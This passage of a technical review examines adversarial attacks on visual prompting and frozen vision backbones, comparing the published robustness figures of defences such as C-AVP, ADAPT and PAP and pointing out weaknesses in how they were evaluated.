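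| Victim | No attack | Ban and Dong | NRDM | Downstream Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14.2% | 50.7% | 82.5% | 93.1% |
| LoRA | 14.2% | 63.2% | 85.8% | 95.2% |
| AdaptFormer | 16.1% | 66.5% | 92.5% | 95.3% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of about 96% on these datasets, so the attack left the models performing close to chance. The reported error rates, like Ban and Dong's own figures, may be slightly too high, because Zheng, Ma and colleagues tuned every attack's settings and reported the best result.

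They conclude that models with a frozen backbone are more vulnerable than fully fine-tuned ones. For their attack, the evidence comes mainly from DINO, where the error rate was 88.1% with full fine-tuning, 94.3% with LoRA and 95.9% with AdaptFormer. With AugReg, it fell slightly, from 96.4% with full fine-tuning to 95.8% with LoRA and 95.2% with AdaptFormer. The difference was clearest for DINO on SVHN, where the error rate was 37.1% with full fine-tuning, 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with AdaptFormer.

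A backbone that was itself adversarially trained reduced the attack's success sharply, to below 30% with full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA.

### Frozen backbones and fine-tuned ones

Pulfer and colleagues attacked 18 backbones, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 and limiting the root-mean-square change to 2.55 steps. One target was a classifier they had trained on the everyday photographs of PascalVOC, using frozen features from DINOv2, a successor to DINO. Attacking the features of the image patches cut its accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%. An attack that used the classifier itself cut it to 0.0%, so knowing the final layer gave the attacker almost no advantage.

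By contrast, a perturbation aimed at segmentation left the classifier with 40.6% accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's task does better to target the backbone's features than to guess the task.

CLIP was just as vulnerable. Its accuracy on ImageNet-style photographs fell from 56.0% to 0.03%, even though the attack did not use the written class descriptions.

They then fine-tuned three backbones on ImageNet and attacked them with perturbations computed on the original weights. The table shows the accuracy under attack on ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

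| Backbone | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Pulfer and colleagues' attack survived LoRA but mostly failed against full fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the 93.1% error rate of the Downstream Transfer Attack. Perturbation size may explain much of the difference, since the Downstream Transfer Attack's limit of 10/255 allows an overall change up to four times larger. That attack also selects which layers to target, while Pulfer and colleagues target the backbone's final features. In both studies, the attack works when the backbone's weights stay frozen, as they do in a prompted model.

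Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, asked what else an attacker gains from knowing about the victim. They trained 352 models from 21 backbones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pet breeds and flowers, updating either all the weights or only new final layers. One type of attacker fine-tuned a copy of the backbone to imitate the victim and took gradients through that copy. The other used only the backbone and the cosine loss. The study uses attack settings from earlier work, and its description of the setup doesn't give the perturbation limit.

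The attack built on the backbone alone beat attacks built on almost all of the imitations. In a test with one ResNet-50 backbone, it did at least as well, on average, as an attack built on a copy trained with the same method on the victim's own dataset. This suggests that hiding the training data gives a victim little protection once the attacker knows the backbone.

Their comparison with attackers who don't know the backbone is less informative. They used Square Attack, which they describe as strong, but allowed it only 10 queries per image, whereas AutoAttack runs it with up to 5,000.

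Transfer also varied by dataset. For a small transformer pretrained with DINO, the average error rate under transferred attacks was 63.4% on CIFAR-10, 85.1% on CIFAR-100, 47.3% on pets and 26.6% on flowers. Like the Downstream Transfer Attack's figures, these rates include errors that the models would make without an attack.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues, Pulfer and colleagues, and Arakelyan and colleagues did not test attacks on models with learned visual prompts, whether pixels or tokens. The closest models they tested were classifiers on frozen features, which leave the backbone's processing unchanged, and models adapted with LoRA or AdaptFormer, which change it inside the network. Prompts change it through the input or extra tokens, so these results don't show how vulnerable prompted models would be.

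### Attacks on models with a border prompt

Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked prompted models in *TARP-VP* (NeurIPS 2024). Each model had a frozen ImageNet backbone, a border prompt and a trained linear layer as its label mapping. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the main dataset was CIFAR-10.

The first experiment gave the attacker full access, including the prompt and the mapping, and used 20 steps of PGD. It compared ordinary training of the border and linear layer with standard adversarial training on perturbations computed through the prompted model. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

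| Backbone | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.5%, 8.3% | 23.1%, 0.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.8%, 57.1% | 14.2%, 0% |
| WideResNet-50 | 80.9%, 40.3% | 12.2%, 0% |
| ViT | 91.5%, 19.3% | 27.8%, 0% |
| Swin | 92.0%, 0% | 34.7%, 0% |
| ConvNeXt | 98.0%, 43.2% | 40.7%, 0% |

Adversarial training removed most of the clean accuracy and left almost no robustness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between the images used to pretrain the backbone and the new task. The defender also has few values to adjust.

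Neither explanation accounts for a robust accuracy of zero. A model that always gave the same answer would score 10% on both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the linear layer alone could learn to do that. Training failed to find even this solution, which suggests a problem with the optimisation rather than a limit on what prompts can achieve.

Some of the robust accuracies after ordinary training also look too high. The ResNet-152 model scored 57.1% against an attacker with full access, but only 36.0% against perturbations from an unrelated network. An attacker with full access could reuse those perturbations, so accuracy against that attacker should be no higher than 36.0% on the same model. The two figures may come from different stages of training, because each is the best value over all epochs, and robustness to the full-access attack peaked early and then declined. The model's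 gradients may also have led PGD to weak perturbations, a problem that *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) reports for existing defences applied to prompt tuning.

### Training on perturbations from another network

Chen, Zhang and colleagues then switched to a weaker attacker, who computes perturbations on a separate ResNet-18 using the correct CIFAR-10 labels. This network is therefore presumably a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker knows the victim's task but not its backbone, the reverse of what attackers knew in the earlier studies.

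Their defence, transferred adversarial training, uses the same ResNet-18. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, ten steps of PGD on the ResNet-18 produce a perturbed image $x'$. The defender then solves

$$\min_{p,\,m}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \ell\big(m(f_\theta(x'+p)),\, y\big)$$

where $p$ is the border prompt, $m$ the linear mapping and $f_\theta$ the frozen backbone. The ResNet-18's weights are fixed, so the perturbations don't adapt as the prompt improves. This probably makes training easier than standard adversarial training, where every update to the prompt changes the attack. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD on the ResNet-18.

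| Backbone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3%, 35.6% | 70.4%, 63.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5%, 36.0% | 77.1%, 64.0% |
| WideResNet-50 | 86.8%, 39.8% | 70.4%, 62.9% |
| ViT | 92.7%, 52.0% | 86.6%, 75.3% |
| Swin | 92.7%, 57.8% | 89.7%, 79.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 98.3%, 89.1% | 98.0%, 91.6% |
| EVA | 98.5%, 87.4% | 98.3%, 92.4% |

The defence helped the weaker backbones most, but it also made them much less accurate on clean images. ResNet-50 gained 27 points of robust accuracy and lost 16 points of clean accuracy. ConvNeXt and EVA had little to gain because the ResNet-18's perturbations barely affected them even without the defence.

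The pattern was similar on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With ResNet-50, robust accuracy rose from 10.3% to 34.6% and clean accuracy fell from 62.7% to 50.4%. With Swin, robust accuracy rose from 41.8% to 55.8% and clean accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.1%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a new prompt for each dataset, so these results are not evidence of transfer between the two datasets.

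On CIFAR-10, the defence also made it harder to tell whether an image had been in the training set. The attacker's success rate fell from 52–80% to 50–62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The robustness figures are hard to generalise because the same ResNet-18 generated the perturbations for training and testing, so the prompt and mapping may have adapted to that network's perturbations in particular. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also attacked the undefended models using a larger network and got similar results, but they did not report results for the defended models under that attack. They also did not report an attack with full access to a defended model.

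The size of the perturbation had surprisingly little effect. Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 should have weakened the attack on an undefended ResNet-50 model, but robust accuracy was slightly lower at 4/255 (33.2%) than at 8/255 (35.6%). Differences of a few points in these results may therefore mean little.

A defence can fail badly against perturbations from a different source, as a test by Zheng, Ma and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned an AugReg backbone on CIFAR-10 images carrying Ban and Dong's universal perturbation. The model's accuracy was then 97.9% against that attack but 26.3% against the Downstream Transfer Attack. Training on the Downstream Transfer Attack instead gave 90.5% against Ban and Dong's attack and 87.8% against the Downstream Transfer Attack, although clean accuracy fell from 97.7% to 90.5%. The training updated all the model's weights, so training only a prompt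 might achieve less. The result still suggests that a defender should train on perturbations computed from the public backbone, which an attacker is likely to use, rather than from an unrelated ResNet-18.

### How much a secret prompt protects

The label mapping receives only the backbone's output, so if a perturbation makes a cat's output look like a truck's, the mapping will treat it as a truck, whatever its secret rule is. A visual prompt is more likely to interfere with the attack, because it can change how the backbone processes the perturbed image. But an ordinary prompt is the same for every image and is trained only for accuracy, so there is no particular reason to expect it to cancel a perturbation it has never encountered. Keeping the prompt secret therefore seems to give little protection. The LoRA results support this, since the attacks still worked even though LoRA's secret changes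 reach into the network's layers.

The main weakness in this argument is that a pixel prompt can alter the image. Bahng and colleagues' border design leaves most of the perturbation intact, but Wu and colleagues shrink the image before adding the prompt. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations don't withstand resizing, so the shrinking could disrupt the attack even if the prompt had no other effect.

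An attacker could try to compensate by simulating the victim's processing. They could shrink the image to several plausible sizes, surround it with random borders, and average the gradients before each step. The published tests don't show whether this would work or how much it would weaken the attack.

Hiding the backbone probably protects more than hiding the prompt. The Swin model with a border prompt scored 0% against an attacker with full access but 57.8% against perturbations from the ResNet-18. Pulfer and colleagues also found that perturbations seldom transferred well between different backbones, though good transfer was more likely when both had the same kind of pretraining. But X-Transfer fooled CLIP encoders the attacker had never seen, so a secret backbone is not a dependable defence either.

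A secret prompt might protect a model better if the defender trained it to resist attacks. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) proposes adding a few private tokens to a public vision transformer for this purpose. It reports that the tokens make the model significantly more robust to white-box attacks while keeping its performance on other tasks. The training may account for that gain, so the result is not evidence that keeping an ordinary prompt secret protects a model.

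## Prompts trained to resist attack and the adaptive attacks that tested them

A defender who doesn't want to retrain the backbone can train the prompt to resist perturbed images. Three groups tried this, using pixel prompts, token prompts and prompts that alter an image's Fourier spectrum. Each group first measured robust accuracy of roughly 35% to 40% on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks, or attacks that took the prompt into account, cut this to 20% or less.

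### One prompt for each class

The earliest of these defences is class-wise adversarial visual prompting (C-AVP). Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) tested it on a ResNet-18 in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*. Here "adversarial" describes a prompt that defends the model. The network already classified CIFAR-10 with 94.92% accuracy, so the prompt did not need to adapt it to a new task, and the model needed no label mapping.

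They began with a single prompt $\delta$ for all images and applied adversarial training to it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'+\delta), y\big)$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images. The second is the loss on the worst perturbed version $x'$ of each image, with a budget of 8/255. The resulting prompt gave 27.75% clean accuracy and 16.9% robust accuracy, not far above the chance level of 10%.

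Chen, Lorenz and colleagues blame the limited capacity of a single pattern. Suppose a linear classifier's cat score minus its dog score is +3 for a cat picture and −3 for a dog picture, and an attacker can shift this difference by 4 in either direction. The attacker lowers it to −1 for the cat picture and raises it to +1 for the dog picture, so both answers are wrong. The attacker can choose a direction for each image, but a fixed prompt shifts every difference by the same amount. If the prompt adds 2, the difference becomes +1 for the attacked cat picture, which the model now gets right, but +3 for the attacked dog picture, putting it further from the correct answer than before.

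With one prompt per class, the defender could shift cats and dogs in opposite directions, but would first need to know which is which. C-AVP therefore tries every prompt on the image and picks the class

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\; f_i\big(x+\delta^{(i)}\big)$$

where $f_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $\delta^{(i)}$ is that class's prompt. As with adversarial reprogramming, any benefit has to come from the network's non-linear units.

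#### Training the prompts together

Training each prompt separately on images of its own class gave worse results. A prompt trained only on cat images can reduce its loss by making the model classify every image as a cat. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues compare such a prompt to a backdoor trigger whose target is the prompt's own class. When all ten prompts are applied to an image, each biases the prediction towards its own class, and the selection rule often picks the wrong prompt.

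C-AVP adds three losses that link the prompts. The most useful one applies the prompt for class $i$ to images from the other classes and penalises

$$\max\big\{f_i(x+\delta^{(i)}) - f_y(x+\delta^{(i)}),\; -\tau\big\}$$

This loss trains the prompt to make the correct class $y$ score higher than class $i$, and it stops falling once the gap reaches $\tau = 0.1$. Another loss trains the selection rule to pick the right prompt, and the last one rewards a higher score for the correct class under its own prompt than under any other.

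The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD with 10 and 100 steps.

| Prompt | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.92% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary prompt | 94.48% | 0% | 0% |
| One robust prompt | 27.75% | 16.90% | 16.70% |
| Class prompts trained separately | 19.69% | 13.91% | 13.58% |
| C-AVP | 57.57% | 34.75% | 33.63% |

Adding only the backdoor penalty to the separately trained prompts raised clean accuracy from 19.69% to 40.01% and robust accuracy from 13.91% to 25.40%. Adding the selection loss as well raised them to 57.03% and 32.39%, so the remaining loss contributed little.

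Chen, Lorenz and colleagues report that C-AVP achieved 2.1 times the standard accuracy and twice the robust accuracy of conventional visual prompting. These figures match a comparison with the single robust prompt. An ordinary prompt had no robustness, but its standard accuracy was 37 points higher than C-AVP's.

#### The speed comparison

They also report that C-AVP is 42 times faster than other test-time defences, which process each image or adjust the model during prediction. C-AVP took 1.4 times as long as an undefended prediction, while the fastest of the three competitors took 59 times as long. That competitor's clean accuracy was similar to C-AVP's, at 56.1%, but its robust accuracy was higher, at 50.6%. Another competitor took 176 times as long as an undefended prediction and scored 91.1% on clean images and 40.3% under attack.

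The robust accuracies reported for the competing test-time defences may be too high. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, carefully attacked a range of these defences and found that none significantly improved on defences that stay fixed at test time. Some weakened the model they were meant to protect.

C-AVP's own figures have a similar problem. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues used only PGD, and they describe the test images as adversarial examples against the frozen network, with the prompt added afterwards. This suggests that the attacker ignored the prompts and the selection rule. The small drop between 10 and 100 steps shows that more steps of that attack hardly help, but it is little evidence of how C-AVP would perform against an attack on the whole defence.

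### ADAPT and gradient obfuscation

Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, show how misleading it can be to leave the prompt out of the attack. They studied token prompts for a ViT-Base. (*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) uses the name ADAPT for an unrelated way of tuning CLIP prompts.)

They first combined token prompts with two existing methods, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed version. The attack used in training computed gradients through the backbone without its prompt. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with prompt tokens at the input layer only. The FGSM attack takes one large step, while PGD takes ten small ones.

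| Training | Clean | PGD without prompt | FGSM without prompt | PGD with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.21% | 87.62% | 78.92% | 1.15% |
| TRADES | 89.79% | 84.87% | 79.65% | 1.01% |

Judged by the usual attack, both defences look excellent. Including the prompt in the gradient calculation removes almost all of their robustness. This adaptive attack solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(f(P,\, x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

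where $f(P, x)$ is the transformer's output for image $x$ with prompt tokens $P$. It is ordinary PGD on the complete prompted model.

A toy network shows why an attacker needs to account for the prompt. Suppose the score of the correct class depends on pixel $a$ without the prompt, but adding the prompt turns off the unit that responds to $a$ and turns on one that responds to pixel $b$. An attacker who leaves out the prompt when computing the attack darkens $a$, which no longer affects the answer, while one who includes it darkens $b$ and succeeds. Training the prompt against the first attacker reduces the network's reliance on $a$ but does nothing to protect $b$.

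#### Signs of obfuscated gradients

Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation, meaning the gradients available to an attacker don't lead to effective perturbations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several warning signs. With full access to a model, an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. If either result is reversed, the gradients are probably misleading.

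The first sign is in the table above, where FGSM did more damage than PGD. The second is the result for RayS, an attack that only queries the model and uses no gradients. On models with tokens in every layer, RayS cut accuracy to 5.06% after adversarial training and 11.71% after TRADES. AdaEA, which computes perturbations on other, ordinarily trained networks, left accuracy at about 66% in both cases. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that the defended models had learned to resist perturbations based on ordinary networks' gradients, such as AdaEA's.

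They class the problem as shattered gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses this term for defences that make gradients incorrect or non-existent, for example by including a non-differentiable step. The term fits poorly here, because the prompted model's gradients worked very well once the attacker computed them. The usual attack had used a different model's gradients. Pixel prompts can have the same weakness. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes a form of adversarial visual prompting for CLIP that generates its training perturbations independently of the prompt.

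#### Training through the prompt

ADAPT recomputes the perturbed image $x'$ for the current prompt at every training step and minimises

$$\ell\big(f(P,x),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

One version uses the classification loss on $x'$ for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. The other uses the KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for $x'$ differ from those for $x$. In both versions, the prompt is now trained against an attacker who knows it.

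Besides the tokens in every layer and a linear classifier, the method retrains the backbone's patch embedding, which turns image patches into vectors. This layer accounts for about 590,000 of the 820,000 trained values. Freezing it lowered robust accuracy under adaptive PGD from 38.27% to 26.75% with the classification loss and from roughly 40% to 29.25% with the KL loss.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results when the attack takes the prompt into account. CW is PGD with a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. MART is a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to misclassified images. The last row shows the results of retraining all 86 million weights.

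| Method | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 94.84% | 3.04% | 0.67% | 1.70% |
| TRADES | 92.64% | 3.17% | 1.85% | 4.20% |
| MART | 52.28% | 12.10% | 9.62% | 15.25% |
| ADAPT, classification loss | 79.05% | 38.27% | 35.94% | 19.90% |
| ADAPT, KL loss | 68.43% | 40.21% | 35.90% | 18.05% |
| TRADES, full fine-tuning | 84.02% | 54.19% | 47.45% | 36.48% |

Eskandar and colleagues report a headline robust accuracy of about 40%, but it falls to about 20% under AutoAttack. Even 20% may be too high, because AutoAttack may not have run at full strength. It should be the strongest attack in the table, yet it left MART with 15.25% accuracy, while CW left it with 9.62%.

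Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the lowest result for each model is the most informative. The table below gives clean accuracy, then the lowest accuracy under any of PGD, CW and AutoAttack, for each of the three datasets. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | ADAPT, classification loss | MART with prompts | TRADES, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.05%, 19.90% | 52.28%, 9.62% | 84.02%, 36.48% |
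| CIFAR-100 | 60.20%, 7.92% | 29.29%, 4.99% | 65.50%, 9.99% |
| Imagenette | 59.95%, 13.81% | 44.20%, 14.03% | 82.40%, 16.33% |

By this measure, ADAPT was clearly more robust than MART on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette, though it was always more accurate on clean images. Eskandar and colleagues trained a new prompt for each dataset and did not test whether a robust prompt trained on one dataset still works on another.

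#### Depth of the tokens

Accuracy also depends on where the tokens enter the network. Eskandar and colleagues divided 96 tokens among different numbers of layers. With all 96 at the first layer, clean accuracy was 27.33% and robust accuracy under adaptive PGD was 18.34%. Spreading them over the first four layers raised these to 40.03% and 24.83%, and using more layers made almost no further difference. They explain that tokens in later layers change how a vulnerable network processes the image, while input tokens change only what it receives.

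This may also help explain why the border prompts of Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept no robustness when they trained a ViT against attacks through the prompt. The group later turned to transferred adversarial training. ADAPT saves storage but not computation. Its training took 18 hours on one V100 GPU, compared with 11 to 13 hours for full fine-tuning.

### Phase and amplitude prompts

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) returned to class-wise prompts in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, but applied them to an image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets where its peaks fall).

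Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness, relative to the average, of (1, 0, −1, 0). Doubling the amplitude gives (2, 0, −2, 0), a stronger pattern in the same place. Shifting the phase by a quarter of a cycle gives (0, 1, 0, −1), the same pattern moved by one pixel. In a photograph, phase mostly carries the structure of objects and amplitude mostly carries texture.

To see which matters more under attack, Xu and colleagues gave perturbed images the phase or amplitude of their clean originals. An ordinary network that had got every perturbed image wrong classified 47.81% correctly with the clean phase and 13.41% with the clean amplitude. A real defender doesn't have the clean original, so the method, called PAP, learns a phase prompt $p^\phi$ and an amplitude prompt $p^A$ for each class. The prompted image is

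$$x^p = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\phi_x + p^{\phi}_{i},\; A_x + w\,p^{A}_{i}\big)$$

where $\phi_x$ and $A_x$ are the image's phases and amplitudes, $i$ is the class whose prompts are in use, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into pixels.

Every five epochs, training multiplies the weight $w$ by the ratio of the accuracy with amplitude prompts alone to the accuracy with phase prompts alone. If that ratio stayed at 0.8, the 20 updates in 100 epochs would cut $w$ to about 1% of its starting value. On ordinary networks, $w$ ended at zero, so PAP used only the phase prompts. Adding fixed angles to an image's phases is the same as passing the image through a fixed filter, so PAP on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network amounts to ten learned filters.

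#### Choosing the prompt

PAP classifies the image without a prompt, applies the prompts for the predicted class, and classifies it again. This takes two predictions, whereas C-AVP needs one per class and would need 200 on Tiny-ImageNet. However, if an attack makes PAP's first prediction wrong, PAP also applies the wrong prompts.

Xu and colleagues therefore use a mismatch loss, which trains the prompts so that the frozen model classifies an image correctly even when the image gets another class's prompts. Other losses train the prompts to keep the model accurate on clean and perturbed images and to keep the prompted image close to the original. Without the mismatch loss, accuracy fell to about 10% on clean and attacked images. The clean result is odd, because the network's first prediction would select the right prompts for about 95% of clean images.

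Separate prompts for each class mattered less in PAP than in C-AVP. PAP had an accuracy of 87.12% on clean images and 37.34% under AutoAttack, while a version with one pair of prompts for all classes had 87.54% and 31.81%.

#### Transfer to other networks

Xu and colleagues also trained the prompts on a ResNet-18 and applied them unchanged to other ordinary networks. AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255, reduced all four networks to 0% accuracy when they had no defence. The table gives CIFAR-10 results.

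| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, PAP | AutoAttack, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used for training) | 94.83% | 87.12% | 37.34% |
| VGG19 | 93.13% | 87.65% | 34.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 95.42% | 87.83% | 41.81% |
| Swin transformer | 88.98% | 84.82% | 10.13% |

The prompts transferred well to the two convolutional networks. Swin's accuracy of 10.13% is no better than always giving the same answer, although Xu and colleagues say the method transfers well to transformers. They base this partly on weaker results from C&W, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error and left Swin with 77.97% accuracy. C-AVP's prompts transferred much worse, with clean accuracy falling to 21.60% on VGG19 and 10.24% on WideResNet.

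On Tiny-ImageNet, prompts trained on the ResNet-18 gave a WideResNet 6.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the 5.33% from prompts trained on the WideResNet, so the prompts don't seem to depend much on the network. Xu and colleagues trained separate prompts for the two datasets and did not test transfer between them.

#### A comparison with blurring

Xu and colleagues treat an attacker who knows the prompts as a separate case, so they evidently computed the attacks described so far on the network without prompts. Such perturbations can be fragile. In another test, a Gaussian blur without a prompt raised the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 0% to 25.92% under AutoAttack and to 56.79% under C&W, but lowered its clean accuracy to 70.57%.

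PAP beats the blur on all three measures, but the comparison shows that a small disturbance can make an attack fail. C&W's perturbations are especially easy to disrupt because they only just push an image over the decision boundary, so PAP's 80.27% accuracy under C&W is weak evidence of robustness.

#### When the attacker knows the prompts

Xu and colleagues ran the adaptive test by taking gradients through the prompts, and they retrained each defence against that attack. The table gives results for the ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including those of a competing defence that prompts the frequency spectrum as a whole.

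| Defence | Clean | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency prompting | 94.35% | 0.68% | 0.88% |
| C-AVP | 77.74% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| PAP | 90.44% | 27.95% | 17.64% |

PAP did best, but doubling the number of attack steps lowered its accuracy by 10 points, so the attack had probably not reached full strength at 40 steps. More steps might reduce accuracy to chance or below.

The attack is also incomplete because it always uses the prompts of the image's correct class, whereas PAP uses those of the class it first predicts. Once the perturbation changes that first prediction, the attacker is optimising against the wrong prompts. A stronger attacker could choose a wrong class for the first prediction and compute the perturbation for that class's prompts.

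### Which gains survived

Including the prompt in an attack can reduce accuracy more than using a more sophisticated attack. PAP kept 37.34% accuracy under AutoAttack without the prompts but only 17.64% under plain PGD with them, even though Xu and colleagues had retrained the defence against that PGD attack.

ADAPT has the best evidence of a real gain, because Eskandar and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the complete prompted model. The model kept about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 2% for ordinary adversarial training with the same number of trained parameters. The gain depends partly on retraining the patch embedding, and it was much smaller in absolute terms on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette.

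PAP kept some robustness against an attacker who knew its prompts, but its robustness fell steeply between 20 and 40 attack steps, so the final amount is uncertain. Much of its higher accuracy on adversarially trained networks came from the backbone. C-AVP kept no robustness on the ordinary network, but Xu and colleagues had retrained it, and their version's clean accuracy was 20 points higher than Chen, Lorenz and colleagues reported. An adaptive attack on the original prompts, with their own selection rule, would show whether the published version also fails.

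### Harmful and backdoored prompts

All three defences are meant for perturbed inputs, and none of the papers tests a harmful or backdoored prompt. C-AVP comes closest, with a penalty on prompts that push every image towards their own class. That penalty acts on a prompt's visible behaviour, so it wouldn't catch a backdoor that activates only when a trigger is present.

A robust prompt can't protect a customer whose prompt comes from the attacker, because the attacker's prompt would take its place. A robust prompt could still be in use when an attacker adds a harmful border to the input images, but C-AVP and PAP were designed for changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, and a border can use the full range. The patch from X-Transfer defeated encoders adversarially trained against faint perturbations, which suggests that C-AVP and PAP would also offer little protection against such a border.

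A victim could also defend against a poisoned backbone by learning a robust prompt on it, but *BadBone* did not include this among the six defences it tested. The trigger in *BadBone* is a white square, another large change to a small area, so robustness to faint perturbations may not help against it either.

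## Visual prompts on adversarially trained backbones

C-AVP and ADAPT are meant to make a vulnerable backbone robust by training the prompt. A defender can instead download a backbone that is already robust and learn a prompt on it for a new task. RobustBench, a public benchmark, includes networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. With one of these as the backbone, the prompted model keeps part of the backbone's robustness on the new dataset, even if the prompt is trained only on unperturbed images. How much it keeps varies widely with the dataset and the label mapping.

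### Separating the backbone from the training

In *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) separately varied the backbone (standard or robust) and the images used to train the prompt and label mapping (clean or perturbed). The perturbation budget was 4/255, the same as in the robust backbones' own training. They used 10 steps of PGD for training and 20 for testing, and attacked the whole prompted model.

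The table gives results for XCiT-S12, a vision transformer, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy in each cell. On ImageNet, the standard version has 82.00% clean accuracy and no robustness, while the robust version has 70.60% accuracy on clean images and 39.86% under attack. The prompt is a pattern added on top of the enlarged image, and the label mapping is a trained linear layer.

| Dataset | Standard, ordinary training | Standard, adversarial training | Robust, ordinary training | Robust, adversarial training |
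|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.84%, 12.09% | 74.48%, 44.39% | 91.96%, 38.52% | 89.62%, 57.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.28%, 0.78% | 52.91%, 24.55% | 74.06%, 22.02% | 72.88%, 37.99% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 88.70%, 1.74% | 87.89%, 42.66% | 80.62%, 20.85% | 79.88%, 50.37% |
| Flowers102 | 65.58%, 0.00% | 26.85%, 0.04% | 70.17%, 26.46% | 72.35%, 39.93% |
| OxfordPets | 87.63%, 0.00% | 35.97%, 4.00% | 85.90%, 38.07% | 86.55%, 47.14% |
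| SUN397 (scenes) | 59.31%, 0.23% | 20.02%, 6.71% | 56.30%, 7.97% | 58.49%, 24.31% |
| Food101 | 64.69%, 0.05% | 12.30%, 5.82% | 57.77%, 9.27% | 52.80%, 23.26% |

Replacing the standard backbone with the robust one, with no other change, raised robust accuracy on all seven datasets, but the prompted models keep only part of the backbone's robustness. On ImageNet, 56% of the robust backbone's correct answers remain correct under attack. With an ordinary prompt, the share is 44% on OxfordPets, 38% on Flowers102, 16% on Food101 and 14% on SUN397. The number of classes can't explain this spread, since Flowers102 and Food101 have almost the same number.

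Adversarially training the prompt on the robust backbone raised robust accuracy by another 9 to 30 points and changed clean accuracy by at most 5 points.

Road signs are an exception. The standard backbone with adversarial training was twice as robust on them as the robust backbone with ordinary training. When Zhou and colleagues switched to the TRADES loss and an iterative label mapping, with adversarial training for both prompts, the standard backbone had 41.14% robust accuracy and the robust one 28.70%. ImageNet robustness may be less useful for road signs because they look different from ordinary photographs.

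One result on a set of chest X-rays is more worrying because it contradicts the idea that prompts inherit robustness from the backbone. With a ResNet-18, enlarged images, a learned mapping and ordinary training, robust accuracy was 40.23% on the standard backbone but only 9.57% on the robust one. When Zhou and colleagues padded the images instead of enlarging them, the robust backbone was ahead again, by 46.29% to 21.68%. They nevertheless describe their X-ray results as consistent with their main conclusions.

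### Padding, resizing and label mapping

Prompt design matters about as much as the backbone. Padding keeps the image at its original size and surrounds it with a learned pattern, while resizing enlarges the image to 224 by 224 pixels and adds the pattern on top. The next table compares the two designs on CIFAR-10 with the robust XCiT-S12.

| Label mapping | Padding, ordinary | Padding, adversarial | Resizing, ordinary | Resizing, adversarial |
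|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.70%, 19.55% | 34.81%, 22.84% | 49.60%, 4.00% | 35.19%, 21.92% |
| Frequency-based | 39.86%, 19.71% | 36.69%, 23.56% | 66.64%, 20.87% | 55.64%, 28.91% |
| Iterative | 40.93%, 20.81% | 35.90%, 22.79% | 71.65%, 23.40% | 44.29%, 25.62% |
| Learned linear layer | 67.72%, 31.84% | 64.04%, 43.59% | 91.96%, 38.52% | 89.62%, 57.09% |

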